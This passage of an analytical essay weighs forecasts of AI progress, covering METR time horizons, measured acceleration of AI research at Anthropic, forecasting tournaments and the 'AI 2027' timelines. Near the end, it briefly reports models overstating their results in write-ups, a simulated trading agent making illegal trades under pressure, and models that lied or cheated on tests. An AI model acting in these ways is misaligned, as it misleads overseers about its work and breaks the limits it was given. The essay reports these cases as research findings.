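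The camps differ over whether human bottlenecks are permanent features of the work or temporary gaps in what AI can do. Either assumption fits a single set of figures, so reasonable people can draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Figures collected over time would distinguish the two assumptions. If Demirer and colleagues repeated their study with each new generation of AI, releases and actual use should catch up with coding activity if the superintelligence view is right. If commits reached ten times their old level while releases stayed near 1.3 times theirs, the bottlenecks would look permanent, at least for software. To test benchmark validity, researchers could give maintainers a mixture of human and AI repairs without revealing who wrote which, then count the faults found in the accepted ones over a year.

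### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

METR measures AI systems' ability by the length of the tasks they can complete. Evaluators record or estimate how long human experts need for each of more than a hundred software tasks, have AI systems try the same tasks, and fit a curve that relates each system's chance of success to the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. A one-week horizon therefore does not mean that the AI works for a week or that it can reliably do a week's work.

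In METR's original data, from 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the best systems doubled about every seven months. METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Going from a 40-hour week to a 2,000-hour working year takes between five and six doublings, which would take about 20 months at the new rate and more than three years at the old one.

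Equal proportional increases in the time a task takes people, however, do not always make it equally harder for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. This matters more for the early part of the trend than for today's models, because Fithian's curve relating difficulty to human time is nearly straight beyond 30 minutes. The human times for long tasks are less certain, because when METR (2026) revised its measurements in January, it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

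The November update also included tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which AI models designed new tests of AI ability. METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can most easily train a model on problems whose answers a computer can check, which helps explain AI's mathematical results of 2026, but nobody can check a new research direction that way. Kapoor welcomed the more open-ended tasks and was not surprised by the failures.

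AI companies have begun to publish figures from their own work. Udinmwen reports that agents at OpenAI complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares such figures from OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's data. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in the original "AI 2027" scenario were more than 110 times too long. But Lifland and Kokotajlo scored the same scenario mostly by other measures and put progress at about three quarters of the predicted pace.

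Naam's ratios are less solid than they look. He derived most of these horizons from the models' scores on a general index of benchmarks, not from direct measurements by METR. Critics have also suggested that some of the tasks inside the companies were impossible. A fair comparison would require knowing how often a skilled person completes the same requests from the same instructions. Even so, impossible tasks alone are unlikely to explain a gap this large, and it supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that tidy tests overstate what AI can do.

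For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, AI alone would put progress at roughly 1.7 times the old rate, which matches the figure Lifland and colleagues use.

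Different ways of analysing the data give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

Leaving out unreleased models can also change how progress looks. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could still see one jump and otherwise steady progress.

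Outsiders can't check the most important evidence. METR writes that Anthropic redacted most of the material METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR took no payment and had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, so its judgement is more credible than a company's own statement. But readers still have to take METR's word for what the material showed, so their trust in METR becomes another auxiliary assumption.

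People who hold the superintelligence view consider the finding even more dramatic than it sounds. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from doubled progress to how much help researchers must be getting. AI improves through more computing power and better methods. If methods used to supply a share w of the growth and computing power grows as before, methods must improve 1 + 1/w times as fast to double the total. That is 3 times as fast if w is a half and 2.5 times as fast if w is two thirds. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3.

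Better methods require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If both matter equally and each can partly replace the other, progress grows with the square root of the work, so 2 to 3 times as much progress requires 4 to 9 times as much work. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 times because discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. If the models' help with research keeps growing as they improve, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

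The argument depends mostly on the squaring step, which in turn depends on how easily more work can make up for a lack of experiments. Cotra's model implicitly uses an elasticity of 1. If the true value were 0.25, as Demirer and colleagues found for AI output and human effort in software, then with the same equal weights as before, even unlimited research work could speed up the improvement of methods by only 26%. Extra work alone could not then explain METR's central estimate. Either AI research is much less prone to bottlenecks than ordinary software development, or AI also makes experiments cheaper, or the estimate is too high. The first explanation seems quite plausible, because an AI company doesn't have to find customers before it can use a better training method.

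Anthropic's staff informally report being about 12 times as productive with AI, close to Cotra's figure of 10, but such reports are unreliable. In a survey by METR (2026), participants said that AI made them work 3 times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, and METR doubted even those figures. Counts of code are no more reliable. Anthropic's staff merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and the METR researcher Kwa (2026) argues that this implies researchers are more than twice as productive. That follows only if each line is worth as much as before. Anthropic itself says the eightfold figure overstates the true gain, and in Demirer and colleagues' study, 17 times as much code led to 1.3 times as many releases.

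In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested directly whether AI can do the inventive part alone. It asked models to develop a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Despite experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, and they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence about invention. The study covers only one method, and a human team trying to match it without having seen it might also have fallen short. It is still the most direct evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 could not replace the researchers who thought of the method.

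The crucial assumption in this third dispute is that judgement will improve along with the skills that computers can check. If it does, models will soon overcome their failures on Epoch AI's task, and faster progress will speed up further progress. Otherwise, researchers will keep getting faster at everything except deciding what to try. Epoch AI could test this by repeating its study with each new generation of models, using several methods that people devised too recently for the models to know, and giving human teams the same budget.

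An AI company could also measure the speed-up more directly by withholding its newest model from randomly chosen research teams for a month. This would slow its progress somewhat, but Anthropic has a practical reason to want the result. Cotra reports that Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the best sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much, provided that AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold, but Anthropic has told investors only that it "may imminently" do so.

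### How all these findings can be true

The studies leave different amounts of work to people, so AI could both double the pace of research at Anthropic and recover as little as 2% of what human researchers achieved.

| Finding | What AI had to do | What people still did |
|---|---|---|
| Half of week-long tasks completed (METR) | Software tasks with checkable answers | Specified the tasks beforehand |
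| 46% of tasks of two to four hours (OpenAI) | Real research requests | Chose the tasks and used the results |
| Progress 1.9 times as fast (METR) | Help with all kinds of research work | Set the direction and judged the results |
| 15% and 2% of a human gain (Epoch AI) | Invent a method without help | Set the goal |
| Commits up 180%, releases up 30% (Demirer and colleagues) | Write code and propose changes | Reviewed, combined and released the software |

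Suppose AI can do 60% of the work in a research project almost instantly and none of the other 40%. By the bottleneck formula, a team that uses it finishes 2.5 times as fast. If the same AI has to run the project alone, it never finishes. METR observed researchers working with AI, while Epoch AI tested AI without them. METR's report is consistent with this explanation, since it found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people.

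Doubled progress at Anthropic is also consistent with a 30% rise in releases on GitHub. Anthropic's researchers have stronger models than the public does and can use far more computing power. Their progress also appears in METR's figures as soon as a model scores higher, while ordinary software has to be reviewed and released, and customers have to change their habits, before anyone benefits.

However, METR's estimate is itself a measure of benchmark scores, so a reader who doubts that benchmarks measure real work should also doubt that Anthropic's models are becoming more useful twice as fast. Settling the argument about test validity would therefore help to settle the one about self-improvement. Readers who trust the tests have strong evidence that AI research is accelerating, while those who don't could look instead at how much of the gain from a new human method the models can recover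 on their own. That figure should climb steeply from 15% if people are about to become unnecessary.

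## Forecasting methods and their records so far

GPT-5.6 Sol's 15% on Epoch AI's task measures one model at one time. To say when a model might reach 100%, a forecaster needs a method for predicting future events from present measurements, and the two camps trust different methods.

### Four ways to forecast

In trend extrapolation, a forecaster fits a curve to repeated measurements of a quantity, decides what value would count as the milestone and reads off the date when the curve reaches it. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, apply this method to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. They assume that the part of the uplift above 1 doubles at regular intervals. For example, if uplift is now 1.5 and the excess of 0.5 doubles every six months, uplift will reach 5 in a year and a half and 33 in three years.

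The hardest step is usually choosing the value that marks the milestone. The team used to rely on METR's time horizons, and it concedes that nobody knows what horizon an AI would need before a company could dismiss its programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Rules of thumb about the shape of a curve can also mislead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that some people expected scores on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified to rise from 72% to around 90%, because benchmark scores tend to rise quickly once they start climbing. The scores reached only about 80%. Even when a trend continues as predicted, the quantity being measured may not matter outside the laboratory.

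Scenario writers list the forces that could shape events, decide how each will develop, and then work forward date by date, asking what companies and governments would do next. The European think tank CFG began its AI scenarios with 25 such forces. The project ran from August 2024 to April 2025, and the team had to keep revising the scenarios because AI was changing while they wrote. Because a scenario is a connected story, it can reveal consequences that a graph would not, such as a rival government's interest in stealing an automated researcher, but it describes only one of many possible paths in detail.

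A forecaster can also look at how long comparable technologies took to change the economy and assume that AI will take about as long. Under a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, if something happened in s of n past cases, the chance that it will happen in the next one is (s + 1)/(n + 2). If none of ten earlier technologies transformed the economy within ten years, the chance that AI will do so is 1/12, or about 8%. If only three of them are comparable, the chance is 20%, and if AI is the first of its kind, there are no past cases and the rule gives 50%. The answer depends mostly on what the forecaster counts as comparable. Williams makes a broader argument of this type, that extraordinary things rarely happen, so predicting them requires extraordinary evidence.

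The last method is to ask many people for probabilities and combine them, usually by taking the median so that a few extreme answers have little effect. Individual errors tend to cancel out, but errors that everyone shares remain. A pooled number also comes without an explanation. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, says policymakers find it hard to act on a "black box number" from people recruited online.

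### How the choice of method favours one side

The longest and cleanest data series in AI measure how systems perform in tests. Nobody has comparable data on how fast hospitals, for example, reorganise to use AI, so a forecaster who extrapolates trends will mostly forecast capabilities, which the superintelligence view treats as decisive. A forecaster who reasons from the history of electricity has already assumed that AI is a similar kind of technology. The result of pooling forecasts also depends on whom the organisers invite, although the method appears neutral.

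Narayanan and Kapoor refuse to write a scenario for 2035 because of how they think technology affects society. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that social effects emerge from complex interactions between people and technology, so nobody can derive them from the technology alone, and that human choices could lead to radically different futures. They also think that much of the effort put into prediction will be misdirected until people get better at measuring the present.

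Kokotajlo's team considers the lack of concrete scenarios a deficiency. A forecaster who won't say what 2035 will look like can't be shown to be wrong about it. Lifland and Kokotajlo worked hard to fill "AI 2027" with "concrete, falsifiable predictions", and grading those predictions gave them a new way to forecast, by stretching the rest of the timetable to match the observed pace.

This reply is partly right. Narayanan and Kapoor have made some testable predictions, but their prediction that people will outperform AI in many jobs for 50 years cannot help anyone who has to make a decision this decade. A forecast can be specific without telling a story. Narayanan and Kapoor could give ranges for 2035, as economists do for inflation, covering measures such as the share of office work that AI does without review or the growth of output per hour. Such ranges would allow for many futures but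 could still be proved wrong.

### The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest attempt to pool opinions about AI risk and other threats to humanity. It recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, 32 of whom specialised in AI. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. Prizes for good written explanations gave them a reason to share their best arguments.

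Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked soon enough to reward the people who make them, so the institute used reciprocal scoring for long-range questions. Participants also predicted what other experts and superforecasters would answer, and those whose predictions came closest earned the most. A summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute gives the median forecasts.

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
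|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts thought extinction by 2100 about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Most of that gap came from disagreement about what would happen after artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived, rather than when it would arrive. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that AGI would arrive by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6%, so the ratio between the groups fell only from about nine to six.

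In both groups, the people who best predicted others' answers gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of AI experts on this measure put extinction by 2100 at 0.24%, against 3% for all AI experts, but that top fifth was only five people. The superforecasters' lead in reciprocal scoring also came from predicting one another, and they form a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts together. High reciprocal scores may therefore reflect familiarity as well as judgement.

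The experts were not a random sample either. Many members of the effective altruism movement worry about AI, and about 42% of all the experts had attended one of its meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of discussion neither side had materially changed the other's mind. They think this would be puzzling if the participants had been Bayesians carefully weighing distant clues, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and do so more freely when nobody can prove them wrong for decades. They point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried others were about the long run.

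Some participants blamed the format, since the two groups met only after months of work and argued mostly in comment threads. The format probably contributed, but people in a smaller follow-up study in 2023 spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject and also reached very little agreement.

The two groups disagreed less about where to direct resources. When the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among the threats, both gave AI the largest share.

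The superforecasters' and experts' long-range forecasts will be almost impossible to score. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* illustrates this with the case in which people are still alive in 2100. The superforecasters' figure implies a 99.62% chance of survival and the experts' implies 97%, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.03. A reader who started at even odds between the two groups would end 50.7% confident in the superforecasters. According to Karger, researchers also don't yet know how to get good forecasts of very unlikely events. When the institute asked members of the public for the odds of extinction instead of a percentage, their estimates were roughly a million times lower.

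### How the tournament's short-range forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by 2025. Four concerned what AI could do. Three of these were about scores on benchmarks, which tested competition mathematics (MATH), exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) and questions about long texts (QuALITY). The fourth was about when AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky also had a wager on this.

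| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| The MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| The QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by much more. All four outcomes depended on how fast language models improved, so anyone who misjudged that would get all four wrong. Together, the four questions are probably not much stronger evidence than a single question, on which the ratio favours the experts by about 2 to 4. Multiplying the four ratios would favour them by about 65 to 1, but that would be valid only if the outcomes were independent.

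Superforecasters were more accurate than experts about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. A general tendency to expect fast change could explain both results, even if the experts had no special insight into AI.

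Another difference is that the climate questions were about whether companies could make a known technology cheap and build a lot of it, while the AI questions were about performance in tests. Both groups underestimated the AI test results and overestimated progress on the climate technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this pattern, but two climate questions are weak evidence for it.

Across all the resolved questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but they failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, and such formulas are hard to beat on those. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy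 considerably. The median may have beaten the no-change formula, but it did not beat the trend formula.

The next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The organisers avoided having to define AGI themselves, but the result depends on how one person uses a disputed term.

### Kokotajlo's "What 2026 Looks Like"

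In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, Kokotajlo published a year-by-year story about AI up to 2026. He expected companies to spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a single model and chatbots to become popular. He also expected governments and political movements to use AI for propaganda and censorship so heavily that the internet would split into separate political territories.

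Narayanan and Kapoor call the technical predictions "eerily accurate" but write that the social ones were mostly wrong even about the direction of change. They say Kokotajlo conceded this in a podcast discussion with one of them. Other people's social forecasts have not done much better. Many predicted that AI would soon manipulate elections, but this had not happened when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025. Few foresaw that people would use chatbots as companions, or that chatbots' flattery would feed some users' delusions.

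Williams cites the essay as evidence that the superintelligence side forecasts capabilities better than its critics do. The technical half deserves credit, because Kokotajlo made many predictions in public when few others would. But it is one essay, and people remember it because it did well. With so many people forecasting AI, some forecasts would look impressive five years later by luck alone. A fairer test would score every comparable forecast published in 2021.

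The essay also covered the easier part of the problem. In the AI Futures Project's announcement of "AI 2027", Kokotajlo recalls that he had meant to continue the story to AGI but "chickened out" and stopped at 2026. He has said that the new scenario feels more speculative to him than the old one did. In 2021 he was mostly extending existing trends, whereas the later part of "AI 2027" depends on an intelligence explosion, which nobody has seen. The earlier essay's success is therefore better evidence for the first two years of "AI 2027" than for the third.

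### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, alongside members of the public. It is due to run for three years, with new questions every month. Because many of the same people answer each time, the institute can see how individuals change their minds.

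For LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered questions about AI in science between 18 August and 15 September 2025. One question was about the Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Within a year of the survey, AI had produced a computer-checked solution to one. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. The experts correctly judged that this was likely, but it happened about 14 years before their deadline.

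The panel also underestimated the pace of progress on software tasks. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers Wave 8 of the survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. When the wave began, the best AI systems had an 80% chance of completing tasks that take people 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

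In the same wave, panellists rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to Level 8, 24% to Level 9 and 11% to Level 10. They therefore considered an effect like electricity's as likely as a larger one, which supports neither camp.

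Forecasts had changed only slightly since the first wave nine months earlier. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast.

The institute asked how likely it was that more than half the panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year this would happen if it did. The experts' median answers were 80% and 2050. Roughly combined, these imply a 40% chance of agreement by 2050 (80% of 50%), so a news report that "experts expect AGI in 2050" would be misleading. If we apply the same method to the experts' 75% date of 2065, the chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

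The institute once made a similar mistake itself. For another question, it described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panellists would later choose each description as the best match. *A major flaw* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that the institute had reported the answers as probabilities, including a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a panellist who was certain that progress would be moderate would also have answered 23% for rapid progress if they expected 23% of their colleagues to choose that description. The institute corrected both its report and *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the results.

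*Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, covers Wave 10, in which panellists forecast the benefits that rapid progress might bring, including a ten-year jump in life expectancy. Conditional forecasts like these show what people believe powerful AI would lead to, whether or not they expect it to arrive.

### The changing dates of the "AI 2027" team

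Kokotajlo's team often revises its forecast dates and publishes its reasons. It has also shifted its emphasis from one milestone, the automated coder, to another, the superhuman AI researcher. An automated coder is an AI that a company would give up all its human software engineers to keep.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | Kokotajlo 2028, Lifland 2031, Larsen 2031 |
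| November 2025 | Strong AGI | Kokotajlo 2030, Lifland 2035, Larsen 2033 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 for all of the update's authors |

Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing the scenario. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* therefore tells readers to treat the story as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario", faster than about four futures in five. In the Asterisk statement, the team attributes the later dates it gave in November 2025 to events since publication and improvements to its model. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* then moved Kokotajlo's date for the automated coder more than a year earlier, and Lifland's by a similar amount.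 The August update changed little.

The team's model calculates how much effective compute an automated coder would need. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms, so a company can increase it by buying chips or finding better algorithms. The model then simulates how fast a company accumulates effective compute, including the help AI gives to AI research. Each simulation uses different values for the uncertain quantities, and the spread of results is the forecast.

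The best-known criticism concerns an earlier version. In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, the blogger titotal objected to an assumption in part of that model that each doubling of the time horizon would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, infinitely many doublings take

T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = T / (1 − 0.9) = 10T

months. With a first doubling of four and a half months, the horizon becomes infinite in under four years, whether it started at an hour or a second. An early date was therefore built into the curve, and the data on what AI could do at the start hardly mattered. One of the model's authors accepted some of the criticisms and promised changes to the write-up. The team now lists disagreement about the shape of this curve as one of the method's "huge weaknesses", which is why it began using coding uplift.

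The sharp change of November 2026 came mainly from METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues tried several methods. A straight-line extrapolation of the recent improvement in AI's research taste (its skill at choosing experiments) gave July or September 2027. Extrapolating staff-reported productivity gains gave mid-2028, and extrapolating the share of tasks that Anthropic automates gave late 2027. The team also ran its existing model, keeping only the simulations in which AI sped up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. The median date in those was February 2027. It was later when the team also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, because many of the fastest simulations had started from a different point.

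These results agree quite closely, but they are not independent, since most of them rely on data about a single company. If METR's estimate or Anthropic's figures are misleading, several of the methods will be wrong together. The February date has another weakness because it relies on a small and unusual group of simulations. Fewer than 4% of even Kokotajlo's simulations had produced so large a speed-up. If the model failed because it left something out, filtering its results will not correct the omission. The team looked for the cause and reached no strong conclusion.

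A surprise this large could also mean that the measurement is wrong. Suppose a forecaster trusts a model that gives a real speed-up of that size a 4% chance. Suppose also, using invented percentages, that METR's method would report such a speed-up 80% of the time if it were real and 20% of the time if it were not. After the report, the forecaster should still think the speed-up only 14% likely to be real. Lifland and colleagues gave the measurement much more weight than that. This is reasonable if they never trusted the model much, as their August post suggests, but then readers had little reason to rely on the model's earlier dates either.

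The dates moved later in 2025 and earlier in 2026, as one would expect from forecasters who respond to evidence in both directions. These shifts also show how uncertain the forecasts are. Kokotajlo's expected date moved about two years later between April and November 2025, then more than two years earlier over the next twelve months. A policy planned around a single median from this series would have had to change twice.

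### Whether accuracy about capabilities earns trust about society

Forecasters who expected rapid progress have the better record on what AI can do. The Olympiad result and Kokotajlo's essay are two examples. Alexander also notes that people who extrapolate trends had long expected AI to overtake the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027, and AI is now nearly level with them in forecasting contests.

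The record does not automatically transfer to other questions. In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between participants' short-range accuracy and their views on long-range risks were all close to zero, so neither camp can yet cite the tournament's best short-range forecasters as support. The result rests on only 38 questions, many of them unrelated to AI, so it doesn't prove that skill at short-range forecasting is useless for long-range forecasting.

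It helps to split a forecast of social change into two parts:

P(transformation) = P(powerful AI) × P(transformation | powerful AI)

Good forecasts of AI capabilities should make everyone take large social effects more seriously, including people who doubt that the same forecasters understand hospitals or elections. For example, a reader might give powerful AI by 2030 a 20% chance, and think that if it arrives there is a 30% chance of a transformed economy by 2035. If the transformation requires powerful AI, its chance is 6%. If the record on capabilities then persuades the reader to raise the first figure to 60%, the chance of transformation rises to 18%, even though the reader trusts nobody's forecasts about society more than before.

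The second probability remains the main source of disagreement, and neither camp has much of a record on it. Narayanan and Kapoor were right that AI could write most of a company's code without making its engineers unnecessary. But they also write that the social effects of AI in three to five years are "anyone's guess", even if capabilities stop improving. That is hard to reconcile with confidence that the effects will be gradual. They could answer that people can predict how fast a change will happen without predicting what it will be, as with electricity, where factories took decades to adapt to uses nobody had foreseen. This answer is plausible but again relies on the comparison with electricity.

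Kokotajlo's team can reply that his 2021 social predictions failed because they depended on how people would react to weak AI, and that people's reactions will matter less once AI can act for itself. If so, the record on capabilities would count for more. But this reply is a claim about the second probability, and being right about the Mathematical Olympiad does not support it.

Researchers could start to build the missing record with LEAP, whose members answer questions about AI's capabilities and its adoption. Once enough of those questions have resolved, the institute could check whether the members who accurately forecast benchmark scores also accurately forecast how employers used the systems that achieved them.

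## Whether the beliefs really come as a package

Narayanan and Kapoor think each camp's beliefs are closely linked. If so, a reader has to choose one outlook or the other, and forecasters should rarely have mixed records. LEAP's members may turn out to have mixed records, forecasting benchmark scores well and employers' behaviour badly. A reader can accept the better-supported claims from both sides if the beliefs are only loosely linked.

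### The argument against mixing

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that combining forecasts from "AI 2027" with their own may produce a "hodgepodge" of claims that neither view can explain. They are responding to the many people who have looked for a position halfway between the two. They argue that the views are not ends of one scale, because each rests on its own account of how technology changes society. For the same reason, they expect that if their view fails, it will fail as a whole.

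Some people who take superintelligence seriously also reject the middle view, in which AI is transformative but much of the world stays familiar. *The future will be weirder than that*, a post addressed to animal welfare campaigners, argues that only two futures are plausible, one in which AI progress slows down and one in which superintelligent AI makes the world radically strange. On this view, campaigners who plan for "transformative AI" in a world that still has factory farms are preparing for something that won't happen.

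On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Ajeya Cotra gives an example of beliefs that don't seem to fit together. At a DealBook event in New York in 2024, a moderator asked a panel of about ten people, mostly investors and technologists, whether AI would probably be able to do everything humans can do by 2030. Seven said yes. Eight then said AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years, so at least five must have given both answers. When Cotra questioned some of them, they retreated from the moderator's definition of AGI and said we more or less have it already.

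Yet the two answers don't contradict each other, because a mix of forecasts is consistent if the forecaster can state a belief that connects them. Someone who thinks adoption takes decades, for example, could expect a fully capable machine in 2030 and a growing job market in 2035. The panellists could have given that reason, but they weakened the definition instead.

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept that their economic and safety arguments hardly overlap and that a reader can believe one without the other. They add that the economic argument has appealed most to readers, including people in charge of AI strategy at companies.

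This is hard to reconcile with "wholesale" unless both halves depend on a shared premise that might be false. Suppose each half has a 70% chance of being right. If they are independent, there is a 51% chance that at least one is wrong but only a 9% chance that both are, so both would be wrong in about one in six of the cases where at least one is. Now suppose both depend on a premise with a 20% chance of being false and are otherwise independent, while each still has a 70% chance of being right overall. Both would then be wrong in about 55% of the cases where at least one is.

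Narayanan and Kapoor say their beliefs share a premise, that superintelligence is incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. But they also say their economic argument would hold however fast AI methods improved. If so, that argument doesn't depend much on the premise, and they are more likely than they admit to be right about some of their beliefs and wrong about others.

### Speed and control as separate questions

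Beliefs about how fast AI will change the world and how hard it will be to control don't always go together. In the two main camps, they do. The AI Futures Project rejects the claims that AI will diffuse slowly and that it can be controlled without alignment, while Narayanan and Kapoor accept both. But some people expect fast change and easy control, and others expect slow change and difficult control.

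Garriga-Alonso argues in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* that today's methods of aligning AI "will probably suffice". As developers have trained models harder, the models have become better at following their developers' intentions. In one experiment the essay discusses, a simulated trading agent made illegal trades when its colleagues put it under pressure, but instructions that strongly discouraged such trades almost eliminated them. In another, training a model against a lie detector cut its rate of lying from 25% to 5%. Garriga-Alonso also expects each aligned model to help supervise its successor. He gives no date for AGI, but expects it to bring enough growth to end poverty and disease if power is well distributed.

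The break-in at Hugging Face is some evidence against this optimism, and others who partly share it are more cautious. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment is not solved* that the problem increasingly looks solvable, but that some early models trained heavily by trial and error lied or cheated on tests. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) finds that more capable models are better aligned, though alignment isn't improving enough to match the higher stakes. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, thinks that political will and heavy investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%, so in his view the difficulty of control depends on how hard people try.

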